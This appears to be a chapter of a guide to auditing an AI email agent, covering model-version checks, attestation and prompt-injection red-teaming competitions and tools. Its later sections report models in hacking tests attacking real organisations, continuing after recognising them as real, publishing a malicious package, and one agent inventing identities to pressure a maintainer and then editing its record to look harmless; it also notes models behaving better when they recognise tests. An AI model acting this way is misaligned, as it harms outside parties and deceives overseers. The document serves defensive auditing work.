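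Ellis's comparison fits the search for vulnerabilities well. A tester looking for the delivery-note attack follows much the same steps as one looking for SQL injection: guess which text the system trusts too much, write a hostile example and watch what happens. The two differ more once the tester has found something. SQL injection can be traced to a faulty line that a programmer can rewrite, but the delivery-note attack may have no faulty line to fix. Its result may also differ on the next attempt, and the retailer will struggle to show that a repair covers more than the examples tried. McIlvenny also said at the workshop that AI vulnerabilities are more complex because they can lie anywhere in the system, in the model or in the software around it.

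Even ordinary flaws are harder to judge inside an agent. A conventional scanner can match the outdated library in the attachment reader to a known vulnerability, but the auditor must also work out by hand whether a hostile PDF could use that flaw to change what the model reads or which tools it calls. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) reviews existing program analysis, runtime tests and tracing tools, and concludes that they don't follow a known open-source vulnerability through to its effects in a running agent.

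The quick checks should still come first. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, while properly measuring the delivery-note attack could take thousands of model runs and days of reading. If the retailer restricts the database account before those runs begin, the auditor can use them to test what the agent might do with one customer's record instead of everyone's.

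## Establishing which model and components are running

An auditor who runs thousands of hostile delivery notes through the email agent learns how often one configuration of the agent follows the instructions in them. If any part of that configuration changes, only a new test can show whether the measured rate still holds. The auditor therefore has to describe the configuration precisely enough for someone to check later whether the retailer is still running it.

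### The parts of a configuration

Seven things define the email agent's configuration, and each of them can change while the retailer does nothing.

| Part | What the auditor records | How it can change without the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier and exact version name | The provider serves a compressed copy under the same name |
| System prompt | The full text, including anything the agent software adds | The software's supplier updates its template |
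| Retrieval sources | Which documents the agent can search, and their state that day | An outside seller edits a product page |
| Tools | Each tool's version, description and address | A courier changes what its tracking tool returns |
| Permissions | What each account can read, write and send | The database host adds a table that existing accounts can read |
| Filters | Rules, versions and thresholds | The mail-security supplier updates its rules overnight |
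| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings | The provider changes a default that the retailer never set |

Sampling settings can change how often an attack works, even when the model's weights stay the same. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software picks token *i* with probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a leak, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. The software picks the leak token 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 11.9% of the time at a temperature of 1.

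*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes of this kind from 2025. Bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded the replies of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A retailer renting that model would have found nothing about the bugs in its own change log. In three other incidents, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

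### Inventories and AI bills of materials

The obvious first step is to list the components in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable record of the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both began as formats for listing software packages, so that a company could check whether it used a library with a newly reported flaw. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, in 2023, and SPDX did so in version 3.0, in 2024.

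A CycloneDX entry for a model can include its name, version, supplier and licence, plus a "model card" with the architecture, training datasets, performance figures and known limitations. The format can also list outside services and the kinds of data that flow to them. SPDX has separate sets of fields for models and datasets, covering, for example, how developers trained the model, how they collected the data, and whether the data include sensitive personal information. Most of these fields are optional.

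For the email agent, a bill of materials would identify the model and the outdated library in the attachment reader. It would probably not show the system prompt's instructions, which rows the database account can read, or the model's temperature setting. The retailer can add these details as extra files or custom properties, but neither format requires them, so two accurate lists for the same agent could look very different.

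A more basic weakness is that a bill of materials is a declaration, usually written when somebody builds or installs the software. If the retailer rents its model, the entry repeats the provider's name for it, so it won't reveal whether the provider has since switched to a different model under the same name.

### Hashes and signatures

The retailer can use cryptography to check files it holds itself, instead of relying on the declaration. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

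To sign a model, the developer hashes each of its files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The retailer recomputes the hashes from its own copy, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If both checks pass, the files are the ones that the holder of the private key signed. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in 2025.

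A valid signature doesn't show how the model behaves. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the compromised model, and every later signature check will pass. An old version with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so the retailer needs to check that the signed version is the one the auditor tested. Checking the files on a disk also doesn't prove that the server answering customers loaded those files and no others.

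A retailer that rents its model has no files to check, only the model's replies. Researchers have spent several years working out how much they can learn about a model from its replies.

### Testing which model an API serves

The retailer's software sends text to a rented model and gets text back through an interface called an API. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical way to check whether the model behind an API is the expected one. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

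The test needs a measure of similarity, *k*. Gao and colleagues used a simple one, which counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. With *x* and *x′* drawn from the reference and *y* and *y′* from the API, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

Suppose two reference replies agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two API replies at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply at 10. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If one model had produced all the replies, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The auditor can then treat the difference as real if it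 is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected the typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, counting each model from each provider as one endpoint. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive audit on one set of prompts cost $0.93.

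Those endpoints are no longer current, and a failed test could not show whether the cause was compression, a faulty setting or another model. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Its lasting contribution is the method, which requires only prompts and replies.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered a provider that was trying to pass the test, which the simulations had not included. When the provider sent 20% of requests to a quantised copy and the rest to the real model, the test's power fell to around 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when the copy answered every request, far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported across many models and alterations.

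Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were about 50% accurate at telling a model from its quantised version, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name fails if the provider adds a system prompt with a different answer. Benchmark scores barely change when a model is compressed. Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% on a standard knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

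Two later methods address parts of this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids query patterns that a provider could recognise as an audit. For each prompt, the auditor takes one completion from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the authentic model, then scores each completion by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the provider and auditor share the random seed used to choose tokens. The auditor can then compare the tokens directly instead of their statistics, but only if the provider cooperates.

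Both methods need a trusted copy of the weights, which the retailer will not have for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. It can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to closed models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell. Of 24 endpoints from three such resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

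Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the claim of a swap without proving it, and that an endpoint that passes today may fail next week. Their safety measurements matter more for a security audit. Harmfulness scores through the resellers ranged from somewhat below the official figure to nearly twice as high. An auditor who attacks the email agent through a reseller is measuring whichever model the reseller serves.

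*KBF* (2026) reports the best detection figures so far. The auditor finds questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the official service answers consistently and a cheaper model tends to answer differently, and then asks the reseller those questions. Across 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 swaps that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. If the retailer rents directly from the developer, the auditor is testing the official service itself and has no second source to compare it with.

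### Cheaper alarms for change

In that case the retailer can compare the service's current behavior with its past behavior. The comparison can show that something has changed since the audit, which is most of what the owner of an audited system needs to know, although it doesn't establish which model was running on the day of the audit. The obstacle has been cost, because the comparison is useful as an alarm only if it runs all the time.

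*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the test to sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in return, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs supply. These numbers vary from one request to the next, so the test averages them over a batch of requests and compares the averages with those from an earlier batch. It can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

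Monitoring of 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly published weights, where a customer might expect more stability. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned.

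Chauvin and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement by using prompts they call border inputs. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its highest-scoring token, but on a border input two tokens are practically tied, and the reply flips between them. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing. The auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

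A single prompt would often raise false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, even when nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts, and in live monitoring the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. On a benchmark of small modifications, the method performed about as well as the best competing method that uses only text, at one-thirtieth of the cost.

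Eight of 53 endpoints changed during 23 days of daily checks. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. On January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. A retailer that used this endpoint to answer email and didn't read the changelog would have had a new model replying under the old name.

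An auditor could give the retailer such a monitor along with the report, since hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year for each of those endpoints. The retailer would also need a plan for responding to alarms, and a sensible one is to rerun a sample of the audit's attacks. New graphics processors or a software update at the provider can set off an alarm, and neither method can distinguish these from a new model. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is unchanged, because a provider that recognises the monitoring prompts could keep answering them with the old model. The monitor also checks only the rented model, so it would miss changes to the courier's tracking tool or the retailer's database permissions.

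### Attestation from trusted hardware

Statistical tests use a model's behaviour to infer which model it is. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code or model it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the company operating the machine can't read or alter what runs there.

When the environment starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware and the software image. A secure chip signs these hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. The software inside can add further hashes to the signed statement, including a hash of the model's weights. A user checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the hashes with published hashes of software that somebody has inspected.

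If both checks pass, the user knows which code and weights the environment loaded but, as with an ordinary signature, not whether the weights contain a backdoor. The comparison also depends on somebody publishing the right values. If the software image is secret, the user can learn from its hash only that the image is the same as last time, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source serving software and a way of distributing model hashes.

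The protection slows a model less than one might expect. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by 2.88% and increased the wait for the first token by 16.18%. They did not test a model large enough to need several processors.

The purely cryptographic alternative is to prove mathematically that a given model produced a given reply, which removes the need to trust the hardware. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for a customer asking about a parcel. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted hardware fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security and auditing protocols seventh, but they valued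 the hardware mainly for protecting weights and data against theft.

### Tying an audit result to the running model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware to link an audit to the model that later answers users. The auditor and the model's owner each check that the protected environment is genuine. The auditor then sends it encrypted test code and data, and the owner sends it the encrypted weights. Neither can see what the other sent. The environment runs the tests and publishes the result in a public log, along with a signed statement containing hashes of the model and the tests.

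A second protected environment later serves the model. It fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights it receives and stops if they don't match the statement. Each reply comes with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to proving that the model being served is the audited one.

The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of graphics-processor inference, but its price table shows $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the protected environment and $0.12 on the graphics processor, which is about 48 times. The lower multiple matches a comparison between the graphics-processor price and the $2.61 price of the same ordinary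 processors without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

Users must also trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype, the vendor is Amazon, which also runs the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks on such hardware, some involving physical access to the memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each user can choose whom to trust. They concede that this makes secrets less safe, because breaking any one product would expose the weights and the test data.

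Two details of the design would worry a security auditor. The protocol lets the owner audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model derives from the full one. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that both models respond alike to a hostile email. The published protocols also lack protection against replay, in which somebody presents an old but genuine statement as new, though the paper acknowledges that a real system would need this protection.

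The three tests in the prototype covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, and none involved an agent with tools. In principle the auditor could load a set of injection attacks instead, but the result would describe a model in a sealed environment. The email agent depends on a mail filter, a customer database and a courier's tracking service that run outside that environment.

### The missing proof

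Before connecting its systems, a large supplier might want proof that the retailer's agent is still the one the auditor approved. The retailer can show a bill of materials, but that is the retailer's own statement. The model provider can promise to keep a version fixed, but the retailer usually has no attestation to confirm that the version hasn't changed. A month without alarms suggests that the model is the same, if the provider isn't gaming the check. The supplier can't run that check itself because it reaches the model only through the agent, which puts the retailer's prompt before every message.

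Full proof would need a signed statement that covers all seven parts of the configuration and is renewed as the system runs, which none of the tools above provides. Hardware can measure the model, the prompt and the filter rules if they sit in the same protected environment. The database host and the courier would have to attest to their own parts, and somebody would have to combine the statements.

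Even with a perfect statement of what is running, the auditor has to decide in advance which parts must stay fixed, which may vary within limits, and which changes call for a new test. The folder of returns policies may change every day, and its hash would change too. If any change voids the audit, the result expires within hours, but if changes to documents don't count, an attacker can plant instructions in one. For the email agent, a new model or a wider database permission should probably void the result, while a reworded returns policy might need only a check for hidden instructions.

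## Testing the system by attacking it

Once the auditor has recorded which configuration the retailer is running, the tester tries to cause specific losses by routes a real attacker could use, and counts how often the attempts succeed. The steps below broadly follow the OWASP AI Exchange procedure, applied to the email agent.

### A test of the email agent, step by step

The tester starts by listing the assets, which here include customer records, refund money and customers' trust in the retailer's replies. For each asset, the tester then describes a loss that somebody could recognise if it happened. A reply might reveal another customer's phone number, the agent might pay a refund above £50 that no employee approved, or a customer might receive payment details that don't belong to the retailer.

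The tester next defines the attacker's access. A stranger can send email but can't see the agent's tools or look up customer numbers. An outside seller can also attach delivery notes to orders, and somebody who has broken into the courier's computers can change what the tracking tool returns. The tester may give these attackers more knowledge than they would really have, such as the names of the tools, to save days of guesswork. The result is then closer to a worst case, and the tester has to label it as one in the report.

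The tester then turns each loss into an attack goal that software can check, such as "the email tool sends customer 4412's phone number to any address except customer 4412's". If the goal were "the agent behaves badly", the tester would have to argue over every reply.

The test environment is a copy of the live system in the configuration that the auditor recorded. Its database contains invented customers, its mail server stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them, and a small program stands in for the courier. Before attacking, the tester runs a few hundred ordinary emails through the copy. The OWASP AI Exchange asks for this step because without it, the tester can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. The step also identifies an agent that resists every attack only because it no longer replies to anyone.

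Test attacks should enter the system the way real ones would. The tester uploads a hostile delivery note through the sellers' web page, so that the file reader, the search index and the filters all process it, and then checks that the text reached the model. If the agent never retrieved the note, 200 failed attempts are no evidence that the model would have resisted it. The tester also uploads notes that wouldn't rank first in a search, since search software sometimes returns them anyway. The tester then varies the wording, language and formatting, and runs each variation several times.

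The measured success rate of an attack depends on how the runs are scored. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, scored its runs in two ways. A judge model marked 19.6% of them as compromised, while a programmatic check marked 15.4%. Neither figure is clearly right, because a program can miss a harmful result that its author didn't foresee, and a judge can mark an agent as compromised when it only discussed the hostile text. For the email agent, the tester can settle most cases from the stored mail and the database log, and should read the cases where the two methods disagree.

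For each goal, the report gives the attacker's access, the number of attempts and successes, the steps to reproduce the successes, and the configuration. The OWASP AI Exchange counts a test as failed if the harm is unacceptable given how likely an attacker is to present that input. The retailer may accept the risk of a leak if it triggers an alarm and an employee can stop the message before it leaves. Working out what three successes in 400 attempts mean for a busy mailbox still requires a separate calculation.

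### Refusing a request and being unable to carry it out

Suppose an attacker sends an email requesting another customer's record, and nothing leaks. Either the model didn't try to retrieve the record, or it tried and the database blocked it. A tester who reads only the replies may not be able to tell which happened, but the retailer's security is very different in the two cases.

| | The permissions block the action | The permissions allow the action |
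|---|---|---|
| The model declines | No loss, with two defences in place | No loss this time, but the next wording may work |
| The model complies | No loss, and the log shows an attempt | The attacker gets the record |

SC Media, a security trade publication, warns about the situation in the top right cell, where an organisation has shown that its model behaves safely but not that the system is secure. It recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker, which the tester can do with the crafted tool calls described earlier.

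The tester also needs to query the search index directly, using the account of a seller who should see only their own documents. If the search returns another seller's contract, the system fails the test even if the model would never have quoted from it, because the software has already disclosed the text.

Permission tests can't replace attacks on the real model, because an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, as it does in the delivery-note fraud.

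Human approval is a third kind of defence that a tester can attack. If an employee has to approve refunds above £50, the tester might send forty plausible requests in an afternoon, then check whether the employee still reads the next one. The OWASP AI Exchange lists approval fatigue and false urgency among the things to try.

### Fixed suites, automated attackers and people

The attempts can come from a fixed list, from software that invents new ones, or from people.

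| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Known attacks that still work, and old flaws that return after an update | Anything that nobody has written down yet |
| Automated attack generator | New wordings, over hundreds or thousands of attempts | Routes its designers didn't provide for, and attacks beyond the skill of the attacking model |
| Human red-teaming | Unexpected combinations of features, and fraud specific to the business | Whatever the team had no time to try |

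Free tools cover parts of this work. Garak, from Nvidia, is a scanner that sends a model a library of known attacks and checks the replies, so it suits a quick first look or a repeat check after an update. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for building attacks. A tester can use it to have a second model write a hostile message, read the reply and try again over several turns. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs tests. It gives the agent its tasks and tools, scores the results and keeps the logs. How well it finds flaws depends on the attacks a tester loads into it.

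None of the three tools is built specifically for delivery notes. The tester still has to connect the tool to the sellers' web page and write the attack goals, with a check for each.

Tools built for agents come closer to the email case, but they soon become outdated. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, provides simulated workplaces with tools, ordinary tasks and hidden hostile instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that leading models have resisted nearly all the attacks in such fixed suites since the autumn of 2025. A retailer can now learn very little from a perfect AgentDojo score about how its agent would fare against somebody who writes a new attack.

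Human testers are good at finding new attacks, but they succeed less often when they have to get through several defences in a row. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 217 people attempted 11 challenges. About 98% completed the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one, a scenario with several steps. Because the contest was short, the failure rate on the last challenge is weak evidence that a criminal with more time would fail too.

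### From 11% to 81%

The clearest demonstration of what a fixed suite misses is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published in January 2025. The institute uses "hijacking" to mean prompt injection hidden in data that an agent reads. It attacked an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

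Staff first repaired bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and connected the suite to Inspect. They then worked with red-teamers from the UK institute to design attacks specifically for this model. To avoid tailoring the attacks to the test, they developed them on a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace and measured their success on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, which the team hadn't used to design them.

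An adaptive attack is one redesigned with knowledge of the defence it faces. The model and its defences were the same whether attacks succeeded 11% or 81% of the time, so the lower figure mostly reflected how familiar the old attacks had become. An auditor who had stopped at the standard suite would have reported a fairly robust agent. The model is long out of date, and the 81% figure does not measure how vulnerable today's models are, but anyone who tests a new model with last year's attacks could make the same mistake.

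The exercise also showed that an average can hide how often the most damaging attacks succeed. Over five hostile tasks, the mean success rate was 57%, which CAISI raised to 80% by trying each attack 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program on the user's computer. Running the malicious program had a high success rate and would have done some of the worst damage.

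A newer example is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injection attacks on models that write compliance documents. The attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time and attempts to override its instructions never succeeded, so some other kind of attack must have worked far more often than the average. The retailer needs the success rate for the kind of attack that would hurt it.

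### What two public competitions found

A small team of specialists has a limited range of ideas for attacks, so Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, invited the public to try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and was sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents had mock tools and written policies, and an attack succeeded if it made an agent break a policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the UK and US institutes ruled on appeals.

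Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times. They broke every model and found at least one successful attack for every behaviour they targeted. Direct attacks, which participants typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in data that the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time, and 36.8% when the goal was a forbidden action. This is a reason to spend more of the email agent's test on delivery notes and tracking results than on what customers write.

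The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be 3.4%. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts, which probably explains the gap. A reader who compares success rates from two studies without checking their denominators could be wrong by a factor of nearly four.

The organisers turned the best entries into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke policy on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke policy on close to 100%. The organisers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the results apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so a retailer that replaces its model with another from the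 same company may keep the old weaknesses.

A second competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder because most attacks had to both cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. This fits the email case well, because a customer sees only the reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a stranger writing to the retailer would probably do worse. But participants had only one turn, and a real attacker can write again.

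Later tests of whether attacks carry over between models showed that attacks gathered from weak models are a poor test of strong ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, an openly published model, worked on Opus.

To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of their attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. An auditor who runs this set against one of those closed models should therefore expect a score of zero. The full collection went to the UK and US institutes, and each developer received the attacks on its own model. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to run the larger benchmark.

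CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model, and they can if they are recent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026 and a three-week contest against agents as companies actually deploy them. That contest should be closer to what the retailer needs to know, because it tests more than the bare model.

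### Stronger attackers against current models

By autumn 2026, the human competitions had the same problem as the fixed suites. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger automated attacker to find out whether prompt injection had been solved. It uses 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each agent proposes an injection, sees how the target responds and tries again, making up to 20 attempts, for a total of at most 320. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far.

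The test has 100 invented scenarios. In each one, a model is working on a user's task when a tool returns text containing the injection. The attack succeeds if the model's next step is a particular tool call unrelated to the task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Most of these actions are deliberately harmless, since a model that refuses to steal data because it recognises theft might still follow injected instructions that look innocent. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker.

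| Model under attack | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are openly published models that do well on general benchmarks. A retailer might choose one to keep customers' correspondence on its own servers, and would then depend almost entirely on permissions and filters to stop an injection.

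The attacker's strength affected the results as much as anything about the target. Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 tries in every scenario when the attacking agents ran on one of the three Flash models, but in only 87% when they ran on Argon. Two honest auditors could therefore report 100% and 66% for the same model if the first used a weaker attacker and stopped sooner. Letting the attacker learn also made it more successful. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out against Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon started from an empty list of strategies, and in 5% when Argon could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

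The test conditions were in some ways harsher than those a deployed system would face. Google DeepMind switched off the filters and other defences that normally protect its Gemini models, and few criminals get 320 tries with a score after each. The harmless goals used in the test may also be easier to reach than theft. In a smaller comparison, with Google's standard defences switched on and a different attacking model, the new method broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The researchers were comparing their own employer's models with competitors', but the result for Argon was unflattering, since the attacker got through in a third of the scenarios.

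Most researchers who build adaptive attackers don't release them, because criminals could use them too. The only openly available one that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce was Prompt Siren, from Meta's research group, and it broke 2 of the same 80 scenarios. Developers have used Shade, an automated attacker, on leading models, but it is Gray Swan's own product. An independent auditor with free tools can currently run old attacks at scale or weak new ones, and has to buy, build or borrow anything stronger. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted red-teaming standards "calibrated" to the adversary, which would at least require auditors to state which attacker they used and how many tries it had.

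### When the model recognises the test

All of these results depend on a model behaving the same way in the test as it would in use. Models increasingly recognise tests, and may then behave better than usual. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has asked NIST to support methods for dealing with agents that recognise tests.

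The tester can remove obvious clues that the email agent's environment is a test, such as two hundred customers called Test User who all placed orders on the same morning. Realistic names and a normal spread of complaints make a better test, although nobody can yet promise that they are enough.

### When a test reaches real systems

A model can also make the opposite error and mistake the real world for a test, which did damage in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

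In these tests of hacking skill, the models had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, it found the real one and attacked it in four runs, taking passwords and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In each run it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued the attack.

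Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, found setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, downloaded and ran the package. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year shown on the machines was 2026. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

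Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The evidence mostly supports that reading, since the models were doing what the exercise asked under a false description of their surroundings, though it fits the four Opus runs less well. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July, and the two organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected anything. A later search, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, raised the number of cases to four, all in environments from the same partner. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate, with access to staff and further transcripts.

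Irregular employees co-wrote the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which calls for red-teaming standards. The incidents strengthen the case for such standards and suggest that they should cover the tester's own environment.

AISI had a different kind of failure in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Staff gave the agents internet access for downloading tools and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine used Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model.

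In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that several cases had no technical barrier, so the outcome depended on an alert human.

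AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits. That explains part of the behaviour, but agents also broke those limits in runs with correct instructions. The rate of one in five was measured on a hard task with an open network and missing filters, so it can't be applied to a customer-service agent. The result still shows that a tester who opens the network shouldn't count on the model to stay within the exercise.

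### What to verify before a run

Each of these incidents involved something a tester could have checked beforehand. The OpenAI example in the table comes from SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

| What must be true | How to check it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines reach only approved addresses | Try to connect elsewhere from inside each machine | Anthropic's models had an open path to the internet |
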